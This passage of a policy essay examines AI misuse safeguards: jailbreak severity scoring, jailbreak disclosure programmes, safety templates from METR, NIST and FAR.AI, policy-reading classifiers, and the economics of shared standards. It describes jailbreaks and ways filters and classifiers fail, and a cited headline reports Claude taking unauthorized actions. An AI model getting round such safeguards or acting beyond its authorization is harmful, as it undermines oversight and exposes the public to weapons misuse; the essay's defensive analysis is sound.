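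Independent graders would have a different bias if their funding or influence depended on finding serious problems. Gleave, for example, runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. As a workable compromise, the developer could give a quick provisional score, which the researcher could appeal to an outside expert. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a similar system in which the company would need senior managers' approval to override the expert and would publish how often it did so.

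#### Whether adding the axes makes sense

Risk is usually calculated by multiplying how much harm something would do by how likely it is to happen. Scores for harm and likelihood can be added instead if they are logarithmic, so a high score for likelihood can make up for a low score for harm. If each extra point on any axis triples the risk, a jailbreak with two points for harm and three for likelihood has a risk of 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ times the baseline, where 5 is the sum of its points.

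Anthropic may intend this, since it calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit". But the sum is accurate only if a point multiplies risk by the same amount on every axis, and the draft gives no evidence that it does. The invented scores below, which assume that every axis runs from 0 to 4, show what can go wrong.

| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
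| Secret expert jailbreak | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Popular minor jailbreak | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

The secret jailbreak gives expert help with many kinds of attack, but only a trusted researcher knows about it and it is very hard to use. The popular one is easy to find and use but only slightly better than existing tools. Both get the same level, although the secret jailbreak could quickly become far worse. Publishing it would raise its discoverability score to 4 and its sum to 12, whereas publicity could add only one point to the popular jailbreak's sum. A developer should therefore consider all four scores, as well as the level, when deciding what to fix first.

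The axes may also overlap. A technique that works on the first try is probably easier for others to discover, so the scale could count its simplicity twice, as ease and as discoverability.

#### What the scale leaves out

A jailbreak's consequences also depend on where the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber compares a customer service chatbot with an AI agent that can act on a company's live systems. The same jailbreak could embarrass the company if used on the chatbot and shut down its operations if used on the agent, but none of the four axes covers this difference.

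CVSS had the same weakness. The essay cites research finding that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. Security teams now have other tools, including one that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw within 30 days. According to the essay, that tool can give the same protection as a CVSS-based strategy with one-eighth of the repair work. The US cybersecurity agency has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores and uses a decision procedure instead.

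This history suggests using CJS levels to describe jailbreaks and combining them with other evidence to decide what to do. Anthropic plans to let severity guide its response. It promises to begin preliminary repairs for the worst class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using against power grids or banks, as soon as it has confirmed the severity. A lower-rated jailbreak could still be urgent for an ordinary customer whose AI agent has access to sensitive systems.

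### Reporting jailbreaks safely

Researchers who discover a jailbreak often have nowhere suitable to report it, and developers can't rate or fix jailbreaks they don't know about. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) evidence of a universal jailbreak, including step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's in-product feedback forms, which had no place to describe the method and no guarantee of a reply. Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution because such problems take long-term work to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

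Developers may also have a legal reason to stay silent about a risk, because documenting it creates evidence that people harmed by the model could later use in court. Researchers face legal uncertainty too, because testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks its usage policy, and the legal protections for people who report ordinary software flaws may not clearly cover jailbreaks.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay accepted researchers to report jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but require them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from discussing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed them. If a jailbreak also works on a rival's model, the researcher may not be free to warn the rival. Someone who refuses to sign has no official way to report a jailbreak and may publish it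 on social media or sell it.

Some secrecy is justified because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it would help attackers. After the fix, there is little reason to withhold a general description that leaves out the prompts and harmful answers. Even before the fix, the risk of helping attackers is not a reason to withhold a confidential warning from another affected developer.

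Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. But it doesn't pay researchers, and it covers only cybersecurity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to government pressure after the June suspension. Another possible reason is that Anthropic considers a leaked biological jailbreak more dangerous than a leaked cyber one, though that would justify a longer delay before publication rather than permanent secrecy.

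They propose that developers accept reports all year, cover all serious kinds of misuse, publish their grading rules and limit non-disclosure agreements to harmful answers and complete prompts. Researchers could then describe their work in general terms after a repair or an agreed waiting period. Developers would also regularly share jailbreaks with each other. The Frontier Model Forum already has an arrangement for this, but outsiders can't currently judge how much developers use it, so developers would publish that information.

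In the longer term, the authors want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After giving developers a limited time to make repairs, it would help researchers publish their findings and pay the researchers from a fund supported by the developers. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the repairs took, so the public could compare developers without seeing the techniques.

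The software industry has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. It receives reports of vulnerabilities, coordinates repairs among affected companies and then publishes advisories, so no single company can suppress a finding forever. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process, though developers can still choose whether to respond.

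A clearinghouse would have to protect its collection of unrepaired jailbreaks extremely well, because a thief could use them to attack several companies' models at once. The clearinghouse would also help much less with open-weight models, because a jailbreak that works on copies already downloaded stays dangerous after the waiting period ends.

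## What a shared policy template contains

A clearinghouse could compare developers' safeguards only if the developers described their rules and test results in roughly the same form. A policy template provides such a form, a shared document or structure that developers can fill in to produce their own rules and safeguards. Existing templates serve quite different purposes, from deciding whether to release a model to labelling a single message.

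| Template | Who fills it in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Company-wide risk framework | Managers and risk staff at the developer | Conditions for training or releasing a model |
| Minimum list of safeguards | The developer's engineers, with outside testers checking the result | A finding that the model meets the minimum or falls short |
| Policy text for a classifier | Whoever writes the rules for a product | A label for each request or answer |

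A company may need all of these. It might commit to filtering biology requests in its risk framework, use the minimum list to check whether the filter withstands common jailbreaks, and use the policy text to define which biology requests the filter should flag.

### Company-wide risk frameworks

A risk framework sets out in advance what a company will do as its models become more dangerous. Twelve companies had published one by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has also written a framework for an imaginary developer, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It is in the public domain, so any company can copy it. Most of its content comes from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with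 EU law.

Under the example framework, the developer identifies serious risks, decides whether each is acceptable, adds safeguards if it isn't, and assesses the risk again. It always considers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. For each one, it defines tiers of capability and the safeguards each tier requires. At least one tier must lie beyond what its current models can do, so the developer plans safeguards before it needs them.

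METR filled in one tier for cyberattacks and one for chemical and biological weapons:

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can carry out damaging attacks by itself for no more than human experts would cost | The model can guide non-experts well enough to make an attack that kills more than 100 people significantly more likely to succeed |
| How the developer recognises it | The model solves, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours | The model does as well on biology tests as three 2025 models whose developers had already taken precautions |
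| Safeguards during development | Security that stops most attackers from stealing the model's parameters | The same security, and training data without hazardous material |
| Safeguards before release | Identity checks for advanced help, monitoring, and "best-effort" refusals and filters | Identity checks, monitoring, robust refusals and filters, and thousands of hours of red-teaming that find no universal jailbreak; no open weights |

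The biology column is stricter because METR expects the filters to withstand attempts to bypass them, whereas in cybersecurity it expects only a reasonable effort. METR took the red-teaming requirement from Anthropic's first classifier experiment. In both columns, the developer can send requests from unverified users to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable.

These entries are specific enough to show when a company has broken its own rules, but they go out of date. Kimi K3.1 Pro has probably reached METR's cyber tier already, since its successful attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's tests cost far less than a human tester would charge. Moonshot couldn't meet the tier's conditions for release, because nobody can check the identity of people who run a downloaded copy. A company that adopted the example today would have to write a higher cyber tier, since this one is no longer beyond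 current models.

The example also has the baseline problem. METR seems to exempt a developer from protecting a model's parameters against theft if a more capable open-weight model is already available. This is sensible for a single model, because a thief would gain little, but each powerful open-weight release then frees more companies from the security rules.

METR deliberately left other parts blank. It defined no tier for manipulation and only noted that the developer should add a measurable one. The Russian influence campaign that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 falls into this undefined category. METR also warns that the safeguards it lists may not be sufficient for their tiers, and that the example isn't necessarily its idea of a good framework. A company that copied the text unchanged would be adopting commitments that METR doesn't vouch for.

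#### NIST AI 800-1

The US government began drafting its own template in 2024. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of the standards agency NIST, published the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), in 2025. The institute has since become CAISI, which tested Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026.

The draft gives developers seven objectives: to identify how people might misuse a model, plan how to manage the risk, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor and respond to misuse, and disclose what they have done. The guidelines are voluntary and cover only marginal risk.

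The template also gives tasks to other groups. Cloud companies can help protect model parameters, platforms that host downloadable models can set terms of use and report misuse, and the public can report incidents. This wider scope fits the U.S. AI Safety Institute's view that a model is only one part of the risk. For example, controls on dangerous physical materials may do more to prevent a chemical attack than any change to the model.

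Separate appendices apply the guidelines to chemical and biological misuse and to cyber misuse. The chemical and biological appendix is 16 pages long and the main text is 21, which suggests how much a general template leaves for specialists to fill in.

NIST doesn't appear to have finished the document. Comments on the second draft closed on March 15, 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's page tracking the draft, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, gives its status as "processing consultation" and lists no later step. In November 2026, NIST asked for comments on a draft about a narrower subject, measuring uplift. Its title, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), uses "SI" where earlier documents had "AI".

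Critics of the first draft mostly wanted it to cover more. *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, recommended a way to report misuse after release and attention to multi-agent systems, in which misuse can spread from one agent to another. It also recommended that the institute separate predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from context-dependent ones, such as those of chatbots. IAPS, another think tank, proposed reorganising the objectives to follow a model's life cycle, from before training to the aftermath of an incident. The second draft partly met that request with a diagram that places the seven objectives along the cycle.

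In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy welcomed the improvements but wanted the final version to recommend risk thresholds. Without them, two companies could work through all seven objectives and reach opposite decisions about the same model, because the draft lets each meet the objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate". METR's example includes thresholds, but its numbers have become dated in little more than a year, while the seven objectives have not. A government document that takes years to revise is probably better without numbers, as long as something easier to update supplies them.

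### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards in July 2026, together with its leaderboard. The standard covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. It lists attacks that a model should withstand and leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer.

The list has 67 components, most adapted from public sources, which testers can combine in more than 100 million ways. A model fails to meet the standard if any known or easily discovered combination can reliably get it to give practical help with one of these harms. Because there are so many combinations, developers would find the standard hard to meet by patching known jailbreaks one at a time. Like the leaderboard, the standard doesn't cover adaptive attacks, but Timm and colleagues intend to add them in later versions.

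They also recommend five measures that would help a developer to meet the standard at low cost:

| Measure | What the developer does | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor reasoning | Checks the model's intermediate reasoning for signs that it is about to give harmful help | Works only where the developer can see the reasoning |
| Monitor internal signals | Trains a probe on the model's internal activations, as Anthropic does | Needs careful calibration |
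| Filter requests and answers independently | Screens text on its way in and out, taking the earlier conversation into account | Changes in wording can defeat it, so it can't be the only defence |
| Strengthen the instruction hierarchy | Trains the model to put the developer's safety instructions above the user's | A new owner can train it away in an open-weight model |
| Test combined attacks | Tests combinations of jailbreaks and reuses successful ones in later tests | Finds weaknesses but doesn't block anything |

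FAR.AI relied only on defences that other companies already run in their products. It is much easier to decide that a model should have the protections its competitors already use than to decide how secure it ought to be, which takes detailed study of who might attack it and how. A company also can't object that these protections are impossible or unproven. They needn't be expensive either, since Anthropic's probe uses little computing power.

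The disadvantage is that the standard can rise only as fast as the best companies improve their safeguards. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped strengthening theirs while models became more dangerous, a model could keep meeting the standard even as each failure caused more harm. FAR.AI therefore calls the standard a floor and plans to raise it over time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that meeting the standard does not certify a model as secure, but that a model that fails to meet it has a weakness ordinary engineering could have prevented.

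The word "reliably" also leaves some room for interpretation. A jailbreak that worked on 70% of requests would fall below the leaderboard's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak, but it could still give an attacker most of what they wanted.

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report on mitigations covers more kinds of safeguards than FAR.AI's standard but is less prescriptive. It sorts safeguards into types and gives examples of each. Access control, for instance, includes identity checks, tiers of access, gradual release, and limits on which outside systems a model can use. Another type is information and tools that developers give to governments and other organisations to help them defend themselves. FAR.AI's standard covers none of these because it tests only whether the model and its filters resist an attack.

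The difference matters most for trusted access. A company could meet the Minimal Standard with a public model and then approve anyone who applied for a permissive version. GovAI's map of current practice groups safeguards into those that act on the model, those that act on its deployment, and the evaluations that inform release decisions. The Minimal Standard tests the first group and the filters in the second. A developer could use the Forum's report to find measures it had overlooked and FAR.AI's test to see whether some of them work. Neither would show whether its identity checks keep attackers out.

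### Policy text that a classifier reads

An ordinary classifier learns where to draw the line from thousands of labelled examples, not from the rules themselves, so changing the rules means retraining it. Anthropic applies even its written constitution this way, by using the text to generate training examples.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an open-weight model, available in two sizes, that takes a written policy and a piece of text, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a label with its reasons. If the developer edits the policy, the next decision uses the new version. OpenAI trained an earlier internal tool, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it when its labels matched those of human experts, and gpt-oss-safeguard is a public implementation of the same approach.

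OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends writing a policy in four parts:

1. Instructions tell the model what to do and what form the answer should take.
2. Definitions explain the key terms.
3. Criteria separate violations from acceptable content.
4. Examples show cases on both sides of the line, as close to it as possible.

The guide advises against vague words such as "usually" and recommends sending unclear cases to a person. Policies of 400 to 600 tokens seem to work best, although the model can handle about 10,000.

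A policy for exploit requests might define an exploit, forbid working code that exploits flaws in other people's systems, allow explanations of how to repair those flaws, and give a few examples of forbidden and allowed requests. A biology policy is harder to share. Borderline examples make a classifier more accurate, but publishing them would also show an attacker where the policy separates allowed requests from forbidden ones. Developers may therefore have to exchange these examples, the most useful part of a biology policy, privately.

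#### How accurate it is

In OpenAI's main test, the model received several policies at once and had to label each text correctly under all of them:

| Model | Texts labelled correctly under every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss, larger version, without the extra training | 32.5% |

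The test is strict, so a model can score low even if it is usually right on each policy. If there were five policies and the model's errors on each were independent, a model that was right about 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right 46% of the time. But a developer that screens text for cyber, biological and other misuse at once needs all the labels to be right.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) also gives results on two simpler sets of moderation examples. On a measure that combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct, both versions scored 82.9% on one set and between 79% and 80% on the other. OpenAI reports no separate results for cybersecurity or biology, and it did not train the models on additional data in either subject. It acknowledges that a classifier trained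 on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

Reasoning about every message is slow and takes a lot of computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of all computing power, which is one reason the company filters in two stages.

Later studies cast doubt on whether such models follow the policy they receive. *LPG* (2026) tested this by deleting the one rule that a text violated, which should have changed the verdict to "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a specialised classifier, changed its verdict in only 36% of cases, while a small general-purpose model did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. The specialised classifier had apparently learned its own standard of harm and often applied that instead of the given policy. Reordering the rules was enough to lower its accuracy from about 82% to 74%.

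The *LPG* experiment didn't include gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons before it answers and may do better. But *SafePyramid* (2026) found that gpt-oss-safeguard had trouble with policies whose rules depend on one another. Exceptions for verified users are such rules, because the model has to find both the general ban and the exception, then work out which applies. The model did much better in *SafePyramid* when it was given one rule at a time with the relevant context already sorted out.

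Newer classifiers can handle longer policies. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports 88.4% accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter model on policies with 51 to 100 rules, though the model identified the exact set of violated rules in only 77.2% of cases. Its accuracy fell to 76.8% on a different collection of rules, so developers should test a classifier on their own policy before trusting a published score.

#### Ready-made policies

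In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of policies that developers can give directly to gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists six topics: graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. The set contains nothing on cybersecurity or biological weapons. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point, and they don't include everything in its internal rules.

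The policies are available through ROOST, a non-profit that builds shared safety tools. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed ROOST so that smaller platforms wouldn't have to build everything themselves. It would be a natural place to publish at least the definitions for a cyber policy.

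The user guide also includes a sample policy on spam, which shows the danger of copying a policy from one subject to another. Under that policy, the model should lower the severity of an unclear case by one level and seek clarification. This is reasonable for spam, since an unwanted advertisement does little harm. In a policy on biological weapons, the same rule would let through the ambiguous requests that most need further review.

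### An illustrative template

The template below is an example with invented entries. It is smaller than a company-wide framework but includes benefits and error rates, which METR's tiers and the Minimal Standard leave out.

| Field | Cyber entry | Biology entry |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Writing a working exploit for a publicly known software flaw | Giving detailed laboratory advice on changing the properties of a dangerous virus |
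| Harm | Intruders break into systems whose owners haven't repaired the flaw | Someone makes a virus that could cause an epidemic |
| Benefit | Testers confirm which systems are exposed and repair those first | Researchers develop vaccines and treatments faster |
| Baseline | Open-weight models can do this for many older flaws but few recent ones | Papers describe the methods, but novices can't easily apply them |
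| Default action | Explain how to detect and repair the flaw, without writing the exploit | Explain the biology at textbook level, without laboratory detail |
| Exception for verified users | Approved testers, for systems they have permission to test | Approved researchers, for a named project with biosafety oversight |
| Error-rate target | Catch 95% of harmful test requests; block at most 1% of legitimate security requests | Catch 99.5% of harmful test requests; block at most 10% of legitimate virology requests |
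| Review date | In three months, or when a new open-weight model changes the baseline | In six months, or when a new uplift study appears |

The biology entry allows ten times as many wrongful blocks as the cyber entry because a missed harmful request could do much more damage. A developer that considered a 10% rate of wrongful blocks too high would have to improve its classifier or its access programme for virologists, but the template would at least have made that rate visible. The cyber entry has an earlier review date because defenders gradually repair known flaws and open-weight models improve quickly.

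#### Fields that companies should share

All companies should use the same definitions because the other entries mean little without them. Suppose two companies each report blocking 1% of legitimate requests, but one means 1% of security requests and the other means 1% of all traffic. If security requests make up 3% of the second company's traffic and all the wrongful blocks fall on them, it is blocking a third of its security requests. A shared definition of "legitimate security request" would expose the difference.

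The activity field also needs shared definitions. Anthropic's four cyber categories are its own, and a competitor that defined its categories differently could report a better error rate by moving difficult requests into a category it doesn't measure. Companies that shared a definition of exploit development could still set their own rules for when to allow it.

Shared policy templates also need common tests. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across companies. It recommends shared benchmarks that report results for each category of biological risk and false-positive rates on harmless requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposes principles that other testers could use. Part of any common test would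 have to stay secret and change regularly, or developers could train their filters on the answers.

Reporting should follow a common form too. GovAI adds that developers should report on each version of a product, because the same model can have different safeguards on different platforms and for different users. A single score for Anthropic's latest model would hide the difference between Fable and Mythos. For the exception field, a common report could include how many applicants a company approved and rejected, and how many approved accounts it later suspended for misuse.

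The baseline, meaning what an attacker can get elsewhere, is best measured once for all companies because it is the same for each of them. A company that measures its own baseline can choose a flattering comparison. NIST's draft on evaluating uplift could become the common method if the agency finishes it.

#### Fields that should stay local

The right default action depends on who uses the product. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that developers should block any request with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. One company sells a coding tool to security firms under contract, and 1 in 10,000 of its exploit requests comes from an attacker. Another runs a free, anonymous chatbot, where the figure is 1 in 100. If neither can tell which requests come from attackers, the first company should answer them all and the second should block them all. A shared default action would be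 wrong for one of them, even though they agree about harm and benefit.

The template leaves exceptions to each company for a similar reason. A company that has contracts with its customers can verify their permission to test a system more easily than one that has only a passport scan. A shared list of acceptable credentials could also shut out the independent researchers who already have trouble getting into these programmes.

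A shared template should combine local thresholds with common minimum safeguards for the gravest harms. Without these minimums, a careless company could set its thresholds so loosely that they stop nobody, and attackers refused elsewhere would go to its model. FAR.AI's standard could supply the minimum for resistance to jailbreaks, and METR's biology tier suggests others, such as identity checks for advanced help. Above these minimums, each company could be stricter or looser according to its users. For ordinary cyber work the minimum can be low, since a wrongful refusal may leave a real flaw unrepaired.

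### Box-ticking and shared blind spots

A company can fill in a template without making anything safer. It might copy METR's example, replace the blanks with general promises, and publish the result as its safety framework. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes one remedy, which is for governments, academics and civil society to grade frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, supported by 21 concrete indicators, rather than check whether they contain certain sections. Grading would expose an empty document, but a well-written framework could still earn an A while the company's filters failed.

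Template fields offer better protection when a company can visibly fail to meet them. The claim "We catch 95% of harmful requests on the common test" is shown to be false if an outside tester measures 80%, whereas "We use classifiers to prevent misuse" is true even if the classifiers catch almost nothing. In the illustrative template, a company can visibly miss the error-rate target or the review date, but it can easily fill the harm and benefit fields with agreeable prose. If a template has to be short, the descriptive fields should be cut first.

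The *LPG* experiment suggests a similar check for policy text. A tester can delete a rule and see whether the classifier's decisions change. If they don't, the classifier isn't using the written rule, and the company is enforcing whatever the classifier learned in training.

A more serious objection is that companies sharing a template would also share its gaps. METR leaves radiological weapons out of its weapons tier because it expects them to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because the materials are so hard to get. Both reasons are plausible, but if every company copied the tier, none would have a rule for a model that helped someone build a radiological device. The Minimal Standard also has a gap in how it handles adaptive attacks, and a universal jailbreak worked on GPT-5.6 Sol within weeks of the model withstanding FAR.AI's tests.

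Separate rules have blind spots too, and an attacker needs only one capable model that will help. Sharing rules leaves attackers fewer openings, as long as the shared rules are as good as the ones they replace. Suppose four companies each have a 20% chance of overlooking a certain kind of attack. If they write their rules independently, the chance that at least one overlooks it is 59%. If they share one set of rules of the same quality, the chance is 20%.

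When a shared rule fails, however, every company that uses it misses the same attack, and none raises an alarm that might alert the others. Companies can limit this danger by sharing definitions and tests while building their own classifiers and employing their own red teams, because filters that different engineers build from the same rule are unlikely to miss all the same requests. METR's example also requires developers to look for risks beyond the four it names, and a shared template should keep a blank row for risks its writers didn't think of.

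## Whether common standards put firms on equal terms

A company that adopts a shared template takes on burdens that its competitors can avoid. Strict filters interrupt paying customers, red-teaming takes time, and a developer that holds back a model until its classifier improves can't sell that model in the meantime. Supporters of common standards argue that firms would accept these burdens more readily if their rivals had to as well.

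### A two-firm game

A simple game shows the reasoning. Two firms each choose strict or lax safeguards. The payoffs below are invented and cover everything a firm cares about, including revenue, reputation and the risk of scandal. Firm A's payoff comes first.

| | Firm B is strict | Firm B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is strict | 8, 8 | 4, 10 |
| Firm A is lax | 10, 4 | 6, 6 |

If Firm B is strict, Firm A gets 8 by being strict and 10 by being lax. If Firm B is lax, Firm A gets 4 by being strict and 6 by being lax. Firm A therefore gains 2 by being lax whatever Firm B does. Firm B faces the same choice, so both end up lax with 6 each. Both would prefer to be strict and get 8 each, perhaps because a serious attack using either firm's model would bring lawsuits and public anger on the whole industry, but neither can bring about that outcome alone.

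A penalty of more than 2 for being lax reverses the choice. With a penalty of 3, a lax firm gets 7 against a strict rival and 3 against a lax one, while a strict firm still gets 8 and 4. Both firms now choose to be strict, so neither pays the penalty. If a regulator catches only one lax firm in four, however, the penalty must be more than 8 to have the same effect.

Firms that compete for years might stay strict without a regulator. Suppose both start out strict, and each promises to become lax for good if the other does. A firm that breaks the arrangement gains 2 once, then gets 6 instead of 8 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, its later losses add up to 2δ ÷ (1 − δ). These losses exceed the one-time gain of 2 whenever δ is above one half, so a reasonably patient firm would stay strict.

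But this threat works only if each firm can tell when the other has become lax. A filter that misses more attacks is harder to notice than a price cut, because customers see no difference or even prefer it for interrupting them less. Common tests could help even without a penalty, since firms could use them to see when a rival had loosened its safeguards.

### The weakest-link problem

The game leaves out the attacker, who can try every available model and use the cheapest one that is good enough:

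attacker's cost = min{c₁, c₂, …, cₙ}

An attacker can choose whichever sufficiently capable model costs least to break, which is why *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. FAR.AI estimated in July that breaking Grok cost $58, so improving the two best-protected models would have made no difference to an attacker for whom Grok was capable enough. Bringing Grok up to their level would have raised the attacker's cost only to $278, the cost of breaking Gemini. Bringing both Grok and Gemini up to that level would have raised it above $14,000.

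Raising the minimum standard for all companies usually protects the public more than further improving the best company's safeguards. The exception is an ability that only one model has. If GPT-6 Cyber can write exploits that no other model can, only OpenAI's safeguards matter for those exploits. Once a downloadable model gives the same help, an attacker pays little more than the price of running it, however strict the rules for hosted models are.

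It is also harder for firms to stop competing through lax safeguards when attackers can choose the least protected model. A strict firm with a lax rival pays for its safeguards, loses customers, and may still not prevent the attack.

### Anthropic's release pause

In November 2026, Anthropic accepted some of these costs without waiting for its rivals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

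Some press reports confused the release pause with a second decision described in the same essay, to postpone the start of the next model's training from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the training delay was meant to improve alignment and protect the model's parameters from theft. The release pause is the better test of the game because it concerns safeguards against misuse.

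Rivals kept releasing models that month. Gray Swan dates its reports on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon to November 17 and 18, respectively. Amodei described the pause only as recent, so these launches may have come shortly before it. Rivals were also paying attention to safety. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) had reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases, although neither was stopping.

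*Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models* (Faridi, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also called for constraints on frontier models. This is consistent with the game, in which both firms would support a penalty that made everyone strict but would still choose to be lax until it took effect. A company's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave without regulation.

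The pause itself fits the game less well, since under the game's payoffs Anthropic would have gone ahead with its launches. The pause may have lost Anthropic little revenue, because it had released Fable 5.2 on November 9 and could sell that model while it held back others. Anthropic may also have already faced a penalty, since after the June export controls it had reason to avoid another forced suspension. Amodei may also care more about misuse than the payoffs reflect.

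Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes an earlier proposal in which Anthropic would slow down only if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. That condition makes sense in a repeated game, but if every firm waits for the others, nobody slows down. Anthropic avoided this problem in November by pausing alone, though delaying a few launches is a much smaller sacrifice than a general slowdown.

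### Whether strict safeguards lose customers

The argument for a common standard depends heavily on the 2 points that a lax firm gains, but little public evidence shows how large that gain is.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to follow its mission. This is plausible, but he gives no amount, and the head of a company has reason to emphasise its sacrifices. Two of Anthropic's decisions indirectly support his claim. It let eligible customers keep zero data retention after regulated companies struggled with its storage rule, and it loosened Fable's filters after users complained. Both changes suggest that the strict rules were annoying customers, but they don't show how many had left.

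The evidence that strictness attracts customers is no better. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, reports that Claude reached the top of Apple's download chart after Anthropic refused demands from the Pentagon. But that dispute was with the military, and people who downloaded the app to show support may never have encountered a misuse filter or paid for anything.

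Investors didn't seem alarmed by the November announcement. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. But the stock had been trading for less than two weeks, and rumours were circulating that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so it's unclear how much of the rise was a response to the announcement.

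Amodei gives a different reason why strictness might benefit a firm, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Many recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. In the game, this would be a reward for being strict, and a reward of more than 2 would be as effective as a penalty.

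Competition on safety probably works best for practices that outsiders can see. A recruit can easily find out whether a company admits independent evaluators, but not how many harmful requests its classifier misses. Customers mostly notice a filter when it wrongly blocks them. Competition may therefore push companies much harder to reduce false positives than to reduce false negatives.

Anthropic could measure some of this with data it already has. When it loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August, people who use the model for mathematics gained little. If biologists' spending then rose faster than mathematicians', the difference would be a rough estimate of the revenue lost to the stricter filter. OpenAI could make the same comparison for security firms before and after it expanded Daybreak.

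### Small firms and self-serving rules

The same rule can be a much heavier burden for one firm than for another. If a standard required audits, red-teaming and staff that cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a company with $50 million would spend 20%. The smaller company might give up on building advanced models, even if its safeguards were just as good.

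Lawmakers often exempt small firms from common standards, but this can give attackers an easier target, since a start-up with little revenue can have a very capable model. It makes more sense to base the required protection on what a model can do and to reduce the cost of providing it. A public body could run the common tests for free, and large developers could share classifiers. Small firms can still reasonably file shorter reports, since that doesn't leave their models open to attackers.

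The other worry is that large companies will write rules that suit themselves. They know the technology, so any standard will rely on their advice, and they can easily recommend whatever they already do. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, for example, requires little more of the leading companies because it is built from their existing defences.

A rule can favour established companies and still be justified. Requirements for identity checks and monitoring put open-weight developers at a severe disadvantage because they can't meet them. If a model could help a novice start an epidemic, that danger may justify keeping its weights private. For a model that only writes routine code, the same requirements would mainly protect hosted services from competition from open-weight models. Critics should therefore ask whether the rule depends on a demonstrated danger, and whether a newcomer could meet it with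 published methods.

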